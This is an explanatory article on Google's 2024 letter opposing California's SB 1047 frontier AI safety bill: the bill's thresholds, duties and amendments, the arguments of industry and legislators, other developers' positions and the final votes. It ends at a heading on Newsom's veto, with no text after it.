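# Google's 2024 letter opposing California's SB 1047

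## What SB 1047 required when Google objected

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of frontier models, the AI models that are among the most capable and most expensive to train at a given time. It would have required their developers to plan for, test for and guard against catastrophic harm, and it would have let the state sue those that did not. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

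In mid-2024 Google wrote to California lawmakers to oppose the bill. According to Local News Matters, the company claimed the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment." Wiener revised the bill several times that year, so this section describes its terms in June and July, before he narrowed it in August.

### Why a state bill, and how it moved

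Wiener acted at state level because he did not expect Congress to act. He argued that, apart from the law on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation in decades and still had no data privacy law. In his statement to the Assembly, he added that the previous ten years had shown the consequences of letting a new technology grow without evaluating its risks.

Google and six other AI companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, including safety testing before release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google and fifteen other companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below them. Neither set of promises carried a legal penalty. A coalition of supporters told the Assembly that SB 1047 built on the White House commitments, while a coalition letter against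 the bill, which the trade association CCIA (2024) published in August, cited the White House's fact sheet about them.

The bill went through the Senate quickly. The Judiciary Committee heard it on April 2, and on May 6 another committee voted 7 to 0 to place it on the "suspense file", a holding list for bills that cost the state money, as LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records. The full Senate passed it on May 21 by 32 votes to 1. In the Assembly, Wiener amended the bill on June 5. The Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard it on June 18 and passed it unanimously after Wiener accepted a long list of the committee's amendments, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing. A new text with those amendments appeared on June 20. The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill on July 2, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin* (2024), and the text with that committee's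 changes appeared the next day.

In its analysis for the June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and CCIA among the registered opponents, but not Google.

### Which models the bill covered

A developer would first have determined whether its planned model was a covered model, meaning one large and costly enough for the bill to apply. The July 3 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, and if that computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of the cost, based on the average market price of cloud computing at the start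 of training.

A company could also become the developer of a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on additional data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A model fine-tuned with fewer operations, or an unmodified copy, counted as a derivative model, and the original developer kept some responsibility for it.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's (2024) analysis, the March 20 version of the bill covered any model above 10^26 operations and any model with similar performance on common benchmarks. The California Legislature's June 5 text removed the benchmark criterion and added the $100 million threshold. Wiener argued for the change by saying the bill should concentrate on "well-resourced developers" (quoted in MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*).

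To illustrate how the two halves of the test interact, suppose that one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

- 10^26 operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- 69 million chip-hours × $2 = about $139 million.

A model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations would therefore meet both thresholds. If the rental price fell to $1.40 per chip-hour, the same training run would cost about $97 million and the bill would no longer cover the model, even though its capabilities would be unchanged. The break-even price is $1.44. A faster chip could have the same effect. At $2 an hour, a chip performing more than roughly 5.6 × 10^14 useful operations per second would bring the cost under $100 million. Because the bill fixed the price at the start of training, a later fall would have exempted only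 the next model of the same size, not one already in training.

From 2027, the bill would have let a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, reset the operations threshold each year. The office could not have changed the $100 million figure, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. The Assembly privacy committee wrote that the Legislature might have to change that figure itself if 10^26-operation models became cheap and also proved dangerous. This was a distant concern in June 2024. The committee put the most advanced existing models at about a tenth of the bill's operations threshold, so SB 1047 covered no model then known to exist. The European Union's AI Act had set a comparable threshold at 10^25 operations.

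### Duties before training

Most of the bill's duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-funded and sophisticated attackers. The developer also had to be able to shut the model down, and had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, its plan for preventing critical harms.

The July 3 text defined a critical harm as one of four things that a covered model or a derivative model caused or enabled:

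- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model supplied precise instructions;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
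- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere, or harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause the harm.

The protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would be sufficient. It had to describe the testing in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it, explain how the tests accounted for later modifications to the model, and state the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. Senior staff had to be accountable for carrying out the protocol. The developer had to send the Frontier Model Division a copy, and an updated copy within ten business days of any change.

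All this had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined that standard mainly by what it excluded, stating that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." Earlier drafts were stricter. In March, to avoid the heavier duties, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model was dangerous. Wiener had softened that phrase by June 5, and in August he replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, a standard used in negligence law.

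The hardest part of the standard concerned derivative models. The developer's tests also had to give reasonable assurance about versions of the model that other people might make with up to 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. "It is not clear that this is possible," the privacy committee wrote. Leaked specifications, which the committee treated as roughly right, put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text from which a language model learns. OpenAI's own guidance suggested that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples was enough to start changing a model's behaviour. That is about 200,000 tokens at most, or one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data. The committee's remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division adjust the fine-tuning threshold from 2027. Until then the duty would remain, although the bill's main supporters in the Assembly were unsure that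 a developer could meet it.

Until June 20, a developer could avoid most of these duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption." Under the June 5 text, this required giving reasonable assurance, before training, that the model would not have or come close to having a hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The privacy committee agreed that the timing was confusing and removed the exemption, which left every developer of a covered model with the full set of duties.

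The shutdown requirement also changed in June. Developers of open-source models, which anyone may download and alter, had feared that they would have to build a kill switch into every copy. The committee redefined a full shutdown as stopping training, the covered model, and any derivative models the developer controlled. A company could meet the requirement through the hardware it ran, and the requirement did not cover copies on other people's machines. The duty to test for the risks of derivative models had no such limit, so a developer that released its model openly still had to consider risks from copies it could not shut down.

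### Release, certification and incidents

After training the model, and before using it or offering it to the public, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to put reasonable safeguards in place and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Earlier drafts had required developers to "refrain" from release, but the committee thought that word was too weak because it could mean only trying not to release the model.

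The developer had to certify its compliance to the Frontier Model Division within 30 days of the model's first release, and then every year for as long as the model, or any derivative model under its control, stayed in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certificate under penalty of perjury, so a knowingly false one could be a crime. The officer had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, explain how he or she had checked compliance, and assess the risk that the protocol would fail even if everyone followed it.

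From January 1, 2028, an independent auditor would also have examined the developer's compliance each year. The June amendments had required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release, but the July text dropped both the accreditation and the certificate.

Developers had to report a safety incident to the Division within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds) could qualify, as could a failure of important controls or a model acting without a user's request. The incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, which ruled out ordinary malfunctions.

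### The attorney general and the penalties

Under the July 3 text, failing to carry out any of these duties was unlawful, and the attorney general could sue a developer for it before any harm had occurred (pre-harm enforcement). For violations from 2026 onward, a court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the $139 million model in the illustration, the maximum penalties would be about $14 million and $42 million.

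A court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused death, bodily harm, damage to property or theft, or if it posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer with an inadequate protocol but a harmless model therefore risked a fine, but not the loss of the model. The attorney general could also seek monetary and punitive damages. The bill voided contracts that shifted liability onto customers and let courts disregard a corporate structure that a company had set up to avoid paying.

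The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed certificates, issued guidance, charged fees to cover its costs and advised the attorney general, but it could not have fined anyone. A five-member board with seats for the AI industry, academia and the open-source community would have overseen it. The division would also have proposed jury instructions that compared a developer's protocol with those of similar companies, so a developer well behind its competitors might have had trouble defending itself.

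### Whistleblowers, cloud providers and CalCompute

The bill protected employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner. The June 20 text already covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers, but only when they reported that a developer was failing in its duties under the bill. The July text also protected reports about any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover or the employer had broken no law. The privacy committee had recommended the expansion in June, shortly after workers at Google and OpenAI published an open letter about the technology's risks, LAist reported. Google wrote little about these provisions in its lengthy letter to lawmakers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), and the company declined to comment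 on them.

Google also sells cloud computing, and the bill placed separate duties on operators of very large computing clusters. When a customer used enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator had to establish who the customer was and how it paid, assess whether it intended to train such a model, keep the records for seven years, and be able to cut off the computing power. Cluster operators had to publish uniform price schedules, as did developers that sold access to covered models.

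The last part of the bill called for a public cloud cluster, named CalCompute, to support research into the safe deployment of large models and widen access to computing power. Wiener presented it as help for startups, researchers and community groups that could not otherwise afford to take part. The bill provided no money for the cluster, which depended on a later appropriation in the state budget.

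## What Google's letter argued

The full text of Google's letter does not appear to be public, so its arguments are known only from press reports. Its signatory, its exact date and any amendments it asked for are unclear.

CalMatters published the most detailed report on the letter in August 2024, and The Markup also carried it. The reporter called the letter lengthy but quoted only the phrase about California becoming one of the "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The report appeared a few days before the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted on SB 1047 on August 15, so Google was writing about the bill before the August amendments, when it still included the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty. Google was not on the list of registered opponents in June, which suggests that it wrote after that, although an earlier letter is possible.

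According to a photo caption in LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*, Meta and Google believed that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands the industry" and would hamper the state's AI market. An Associated Press photo caption in BTA's *California AI Regulations* listed both companies among those arguing that the bill would stifle innovation. Neither caption mentioned the letter or separated Google's reasons from Meta's.

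These reports do not explain which provisions Google attacked or what evidence it offered. Trade associations set out similar objections at greater length, and Google had ties to at least two of them. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reported that Google belonged to TechNet. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, an article about a later dispute, reported that Google helps to fund the Chamber of Progress. But a company may disagree with its trade association. Anthropic also belonged to TechNet, yet it offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. The associations' letters therefore show how the industry developed an objection, but they don't establish what Google wrote.

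### Would AI companies leave California?

Google's phrase covered both developing and deploying AI in California. A company might respond to an unfavourable law by moving its researchers and data centres elsewhere, or by staying but no longer offering its models to Californians.

Wiener argued that companies threatening to relocate would gain nothing by it, because the bill applied to developers that did business in California, wherever they trained their models. If Google had moved to Texas, it would have paid for the move and still had to comply, unless it gave up all its business in what was then the world's fifth-largest economy. Lovely considered an exodus unlikely for the same reason.

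Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, warned in an August 7 letter to Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She called this "not entirely speculative," since Meta had recently decided not to release advanced multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) in Europe because of the rules there.

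Meta's decision is better evidence than a general warning because a large developer had actually kept a product out of a rich market. But the comparison with SB 1047 is imperfect. Meta could avoid European rules on a product by not offering it in Europe. On Wiener's reading, a developer that kept a model from Californians but did other business in the state would still have had the bill's main duties, including testing the model and writing a safety and security protocol for it, though withholding the model might have reduced the risk of a lawsuit over harm in California.

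Speaking at the startup incubator Y Combinator in July, Wiener also recalled that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law had warned that "everyone was going to leave California if we passed it." "That did not happen," he said, according to The Markup.

The privacy law is a reason to doubt predictions of a mass departure. It is weaker evidence about smaller effects, such as a new laboratory opening in another state or an investor choosing a company abroad, because projects that California never received are hard to count. The two measures also differ in what they regulate, since the privacy law concerns how companies handle people's data, while SB 1047 would have set conditions on training and releasing a product.

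Opponents made this more modest claim in September, when they asked Newsom to veto the bill. In a coalition letter published by CCIA (2024), they warned that investors would see the law as hostile and move their money to technology centres in other states or abroad. They tied this to the state budget, arguing that California stood to collect tax from AI companies and from the many other businesses that AI would make more profitable. California could lose this investment even if every existing developer stayed. The doing-business rule only partly answers this concern. An investor who moved money to a company in another state would not have escaped the bill if that company sold a covered model in California, but an investor who expected California to pass more such laws might still have preferred to invest elsewhere.

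Google also compared California with the rest of the world. The bill's narrow scope weakens that comparison, since the European Union's threshold was ten times lower. California could have become one of the least favourable places in the world only because of the weight of the duties on a few very large developers. Those duties were considerable, and Google was one of the companies most likely to face them.

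### Did the bill misunderstand the industry?

The charge in the LAist caption, that the bill misunderstood the industry, is too brief to test by itself. Trade associations made a more specific version of it, arguing that lawmakers should regulate how people use AI, not how it is developed. CCIA's veto request, for example, objected to legislation that "regulates the development of technology itself."

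The California Chamber of Commerce applied this argument to liability. In a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in June, the Chamber wrote that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm." It argued that a developer could not foresee or block every use of a general-purpose model. This is a reasonable concern about ordinary misuse, because a company that sells a model to millions of people knows little about most of them, and the same model may help both a chemistry student and a poisoner.

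This argument is less persuasive for the harms SB 1047 covers. A person who uses a model to build a biological weapon may be beyond the reach of any court, and could not pay for the damage anyway. Only the developer can test the model before anyone else has it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told CalMatters that technology companies were now facing the standards that apply to "pretty much all other products" in America, and that liability was "alien to tech."

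The bill also required less of developers than the Chamber's wording implied. It called for reasonable assurance against unreasonable risks and excluded harm from information already public. The privacy committee called the requirements "not onerous" because the risk assessments resembled national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. But the committee's doubts about fine-tuning supported the industry's complaint about unforeseeable uses of derivative models.

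The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would damage the state's AI market by favouring large companies. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the group described frontier models as the foundation on which startups build their applications. It objected that the bill treated these models more strictly than derivative models, which it said large companies favoured. Its example was the duty to report safety incidents, which fell on the original developer even when the incident involved a derivative. In an April letter, the Chamber of Progress (2024) asked that any regulation "apply fairly across approaches."

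The privacy committee found a real gap in how the June 5 text treated derivatives. A company could train a model, copy it unchanged to other hardware and claim that the copy was an exempt derivative. This was not the gap the group had described. The committee closed it by making developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives. That removed an advantage for large developers by adding to their duties, which was not the remedy the industry wanted. The bill had little direct effect on startups, with or without this change. A startup that trained its own model fell under the bill only if the computing power cost more than $100 million, and one that built an application on another company's model did not become that model's developer by doing so.

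Startups could still have suffered indirectly. Many build on open-source models, and they would have had fewer to choose from if the companies that release those models had become more cautious. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the software company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, open-source models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. But The Markup reported that three of the six best open-source models already came from China, according to a ranking Stoica helped devise. Chinese developers had reached that position without SB 1047, so a later Chinese lead would not have shown that the bill was to blame.

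Press accounts do not show whether Google raised the bill's effect on open-source software in its letter, which was Meta's main concern. Google had itself released BERT, a language model that laid the groundwork for systems such as ChatGPT, as open-source software in 2018.

### Federal or state rules

Many opponents argued that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models. CalMatters did not quote Google on this point, and the closest documented link is TechNet's position. According to Lovely, TechNet and other associations said that the federal government was already addressing AI safety and that California should wait for the national standards being prepared.

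The associations had made this argument since the spring. On March 26, a coalition letter from CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, told senators that AI safety was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level" and that the bill would add confusion to already fragmenting rules. A coalition letter published on May 8 by SIIA (2024), a software industry association, used the same words. Both letters also criticized the duty to make a "positive safety determination" before training. The Assembly removed that duty from the bill in June, but this did not affect the argument that AI safety was a federal matter.

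Federal measures in 2024 were mostly voluntary or temporary. The August letter that CCIA published cited the companies' commitments to the White House and new guidance and tools that the Commerce Department announced 270 days after President Biden's executive order on AI. Guidance can improve practice, but a developer that ignores it does not face the penalties in SB 1047. Wiener objected to relying on voluntary promises because "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five ..." or what pressure for profit they would be under.

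There is a serious case for a single national standard because a company usually trains one model and offers it throughout the country. If California required a safety incident report within 72 hours, another state could require one within 24 and define an incident differently. A third could demand tests that the first two did not recognise. The developer would have to satisfy all of them, so in practice the strictest rule on each point would apply nationwide. This was more than a theoretical worry, since California legislators began the 2024 session with over 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still moving in August.

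SB 1047 dealt with biological and nuclear weapons and with attacks on critical infrastructure. Federal agencies employ specialists and hold classified information on these subjects. A new state office would have had to build that expertise or borrow it. OpenAI (2024) also favoured federal regulation and told Wiener that the most serious risks were matters of national security.

The last consideration is who should make the rules. Wiener replied to the threat of relocation that SB 1047 would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. The more convincing that reply is, the more the bill looks like a national rule that one state's legislature made for people who cannot vote in its elections. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, acknowledged this in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, where he compared SB 1047 with another California bill,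 which he called "a Federal law in California guise," and agreed that federal legislation would have been the best solution.

Wiener agreed too, telling Lovely that he would prefer "one strong federal law," but in July he told startup founders, "I don't have any confidence the federal government is going to act." Fortune (2024) reported that Congress had held numerous hearings on AI in 2023 and had then mostly given up on legislating until after the November 2024 elections. California had already passed its own laws on data privacy and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally) after Congress failed to act, and Wiener had written the net neutrality law.

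The national standards that the associations wanted to wait for were also uncertain. They depended on Biden's executive order, which the Republican Party promised to repeal in the platform it adopted in July 2024. Postponing SB 1047 in favour of those standards would have meant relying on the result of the election that November.

The two sides therefore disagreed more about what a state should do while Congress did nothing than about the ideal arrangement. Supporters could point out that a state law need not be permanent, because Congress can displace it with a federal law on the same subject (federal preemption). Mowshowitz wrote that he would be glad to see a similar federal bill supersede SB 1047. Opponents had reason to doubt that a state law would be so easy to replace, because companies build their procedures around the first binding rule and other legislatures copy it. Wiener himself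 praised the 2018 privacy law for having "set a standard."

### Lofgren's exchange with Wiener

In her letter, Lofgren addressed the question of state action and objected that any such law would be premature. She argued that "the science surrounding AI safety is still in its infancy" and that the bill relied on standards that did not yet exist. She also thought it focused on hypothetical existential risks at the expense of harms that were already visible, including misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes.

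Wiener replied on August 11. He noted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency responsible for technical standards, had just issued a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, and said the bill was meant to evolve with such guidance. He argued that legislators who waited for complete standards would never legislate. On other harms, he pointed out that California considers its bills one at a time, and listed separate bills on deepfakes, election deception and automated discrimination. He added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed those bills.

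His answer on timing is stronger than it may look, because the bill required each developer to choose and justify its own tests and did not fix a particular test in law. But if experts could not yet agree on which tests were adequate, a developer could not be sure that a court would accept the ones it had chosen, and the attorney general could sue before any harm occurred.

Lofgren's two objections lead to different conclusions. If California is the wrong government to impose these rules, an identical federal law should be acceptable, but if the science is too immature, a federal law would be premature too. To tell the two objections apart, Mowshowitz asked OpenAI, when it announced its opposition later that month, whether it would support the same duties if Congress enacted them and federal agencies enforced them. The question also applies to Google. Its position is unclear from its one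 widely quoted phrase, because a complaint about an unfavourable jurisdiction could be about either the state or the duties.

Lofgren's district covers much of Silicon Valley, and Lovely reported that Lofgren had received hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. These connections are a reason to examine her claims closely, but they do not make them wrong, and other members of Congress shared her concerns. On August 19, after the bill's main amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly, acknowledging the improvements but still finding "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill."

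When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Newsom against the bill, it cited Lofgren's letter and a statement by Ro Khanna, another Silicon Valley Democrat in Congress. Business groups could then say that members of the governor's own party shared their opposition.

### The near silence on whistleblowers

Google's letter contained little about the bill's protections for whistleblowers, and the same was true of Meta's and Microsoft's letters, according to The Markup. The subject mattered to Google because some of its current and former employees had signed the June open letter on AI's risks. The signatories argued that existing protections fell short "because they focus on illegal activity," while many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

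The broader protections in the July text addressed that complaint. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supported the bill, gave an example of the kind of incident they might bring to light. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that internal safety rules required. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented the release or led an employee to report it promptly.

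Google's reticence about these provisions may mean that it had no objection to them, or that it saw little to gain from publicly opposing protection for its own staff. Either way, Google opposed the bill as a whole, and without the bill its employees would not have received the new protections.

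## Other developers, the August amendments and the veto

Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, also took positions on SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. Like Google, they all had a stake in frontier models.

| Developer | Main objection | What it would have accepted | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No agreed safety tests; burdens on open-source models | No specific amendments reported | Also opposed the bill |
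| Microsoft | Preferred national law | A national law | Neutral, where Google was opposed |
| OpenAI | State regulation of national security risks | Federal rules, with states handling narrower issues | Also opposed the bill and predicted harm to California |
| Anthropic | Enforcement before any harm had occurred | A narrower bill based on deterrence | Came to judge the burden feasible |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | None reported | The bill | Supported the bill |

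### Meta and Microsoft

In June, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist," because industry and governments were still working out which safety benchmarks to use. He also complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers."

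The second complaint reflected Meta's business. The Markup reported that people had downloaded Llama, Meta's open language model, more than 300 million times. Meta cannot withdraw those copies or see how people use them, whereas a company that keeps a model on its own servers can block a customer or change the model. Wiener answered that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing." That was true, but Meta's argument was that fear of liability would discourage open releases.

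Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of developing the most capable models safely. Press reports mention no amendments that would have won Meta's support.

According to the Washington Examiner, Meta said that lawmakers "fundamentally misunderstand" the technology. The LAist caption attributed nearly the same words to both Meta and Google, but the wording may have come from Meta alone.

Microsoft also sent lawmakers a lengthy letter proposing substantial amendments. Although it said it would prefer a national law, it described itself as neutral on the bill.

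### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote letters on August 21, six days after the bill's main amendments. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He argued that states would compete with federal agencies for the few experts on the gravest risks, which would weaken the country's defences. He also predicted that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers to leave California. This prediction resembled Google's warning, but Kwon supported it mainly by quoting Lofgren.

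OpenAI was willing to accept state laws on narrower subjects, such as bias in hiring and deepfakes. It also supported three bills in Congress that, as Kwon described them, would give congressional backing to the new U.S. AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and strengthen AI education. None of those aims involved requiring developers to test their models before release, so the bills were not a federal substitute for SB 1047.

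Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although Kwon objected to giving state bodies authority over the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, his objection was to who would enforce the rules. He named no duty that developers would find impossible or too costly to meet.

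On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support SB 1047 as written but would support the bill if the Legislature made all the changes the company proposed.

Anthropic mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company saw a substantial risk that state agencies would be wrong about which measures prevent catastrophes.

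Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence. A developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it and be honest about it, but would decide what it contained. If a weakness in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued in its letter that a laptop manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to avoid helping with one.

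Deterrence works only on a company that takes the risk seriously and could pay for the damage. Anthropic acknowledged that sceptics could choose, "at their own peril," not to guard against risks they did not believe in, a choice that would also endanger the public.

After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," although it was not certain of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic wanted. Wiener had kept the identity checks on large cloud customers, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (Anthropic had wanted 15 days), and most of the whistleblower protections that Anthropic considered too broad.

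Amodei expected the amended bill to impose "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours." This is the best evidence against Google's complaint, because it came from a competitor that would have faced the same main duties with far less money. He also noted that the required protocols resembled policies that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted. But he was judging the amended bill, and Google had written about a stricter version. The customer checks would also have applied to Google's cloud business.

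Amodei agreed with Kwon that the federal government might in theory be best placed to deal with catastrophic risks. But he doubted that Congress would act in time, because he thought serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years. He suggested that California could draw on guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which would give the state some of the federal expertise that Kwon said it lacked.

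Anthropic viewed SB 1047 less favourably the following year, when it endorsed Wiener's next AI safety bill and wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the earlier attempt.

### Elon Musk

Musk said in late August that California should probably pass the bill, and acknowledged that this would upset some people. Some opponents suspected a commercial motive, since the bill would also have burdened xAI's competitors. But Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years, and xAI would have had the same duties as Google once it trained a large enough model. His support shows that the head of a California AI company thought the duties were worth accepting, whether or not they were light.

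### What the August amendments changed

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill on August 15 with extensive amendments. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill. Google's known objections are too general to match with particular amendments, so one can only ask whether each amendment made it less burdensome to develop and deploy AI in California.

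The first major amendment replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care. This changed the test from how confident a developer could be that its model was safe to how the developer had behaved. If a developer had run every test that experts recommended and someone then found a dangerous use that no expert had foreseen, the state could have argued under the old standard that the tests had not provided enough assurance. Under the new standard, the developer could have answered that it had done what a careful company would do. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol and how well it had investigated the risks.

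The change also brought California closer to the negligence rules companies already faced elsewhere, which partly addressed Google's complaint about the state. It did not settle which tests were good enough, which was Meta's concern.

The second amendment removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, which would update the computing threshold, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors. The Board of Frontier Models remained and grew from five members to nine. Google would therefore have faced no new office, but it would still have faced state oversight. That oversight became stricter in one respect, because the rules for auditors would now be binding. Developers would also have had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, rather than only send them to the Division.

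The third amendment removed the penalty of perjury. Developers would instead send the attorney general a statement of compliance, which would be subject to existing law on false documents. Y Combinator had circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 startup founders, warning that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Wiener disputed this, since perjury requires lying. The amendment ended the argument and reduced the personal risk to senior executives, including Google's, though no report shows that Google had raised the point.

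The fourth amendment narrowed the state's power to enforce the bill before harm occurred, and probably did the most to reduce the burden on a company like Google. Calvin wrote that developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. This removed the fine of about $14 million that a developer with an inadequate protocol but a harmless $139 million model would have risked under the July version. The attorney general could still ask a court to order the developer to comply before any harm occurred, but under existing California law the state would have had to show a threat of irreparable injury. Amodei called this remaining power "a vector for overreach."

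The fifth amendment set a $10 million floor for fine-tuned models. A company that spent less than that on computing power to fine-tune an existing covered model would not become a developer under the bill, and no state agency could change the figure. At the prices used earlier to illustrate the training threshold, the floor would have made no immediate difference:

- 3 × 10^25 operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) = 7.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 21 million chip-hours.
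- 21 million chip-hours × $2 = about $42 million.

A company that reached the bill's existing threshold for fine-tuning would already have spent four times the spending floor. The floor would have begun to matter if the price of a chip-hour fell below about 48 cents, or if the state lowered the operations threshold. Its main effect was to reassure startups and open-source developers that the bill would not cover them later. The floor did little for Google as an original developer, because Google would still have had to consider what others might do with its models. A separate clarification helped Google more by limiting a developer's responsibility to harms that its model had caused or materially enabled.

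Two smaller changes also affected Google. Developers could now record their tests before release instead of specifying them before training began. Google was also both a cloud provider and a developer that sold access to its models, and Wiener dropped the uniform price schedules for both groups.

Google does not appear to have publicly changed its position after these amendments, and business groups continued to oppose the bill. On August 23, the California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. In a September 6 coalition letter published by CCIA, opponents still complained of "unrealistic guarantees" and of liability "regardless of culpability." Those criticisms did not describe the amended bill well, since a developer could have met its standard by taking reasonable care.

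### The final votes and the employees' statement

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day by 30 to 9. Early counts differed, probably because legislators can add their votes after the roll call. Fortune (2024) first reported the Assembly vote as 41 to 9. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave it as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and put the Senate vote at 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Nine senators voted against the amended bill, up from one in May, even though the new version was milder.

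On September 9, at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* put the number at around 120 and listed Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, among their employers. Axios did not say how many of the signatories worked at DeepMind.

The signatories wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure easier, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had worked at Google, and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal. The statement shows that some people with experience inside these companies thought the duties were workable, but not how common that view was among their colleagues, since people who opposed the bill or had no opinion had no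 reason to sign.

Google's former researchers did not all agree. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed the bill.

### Newsom's veto

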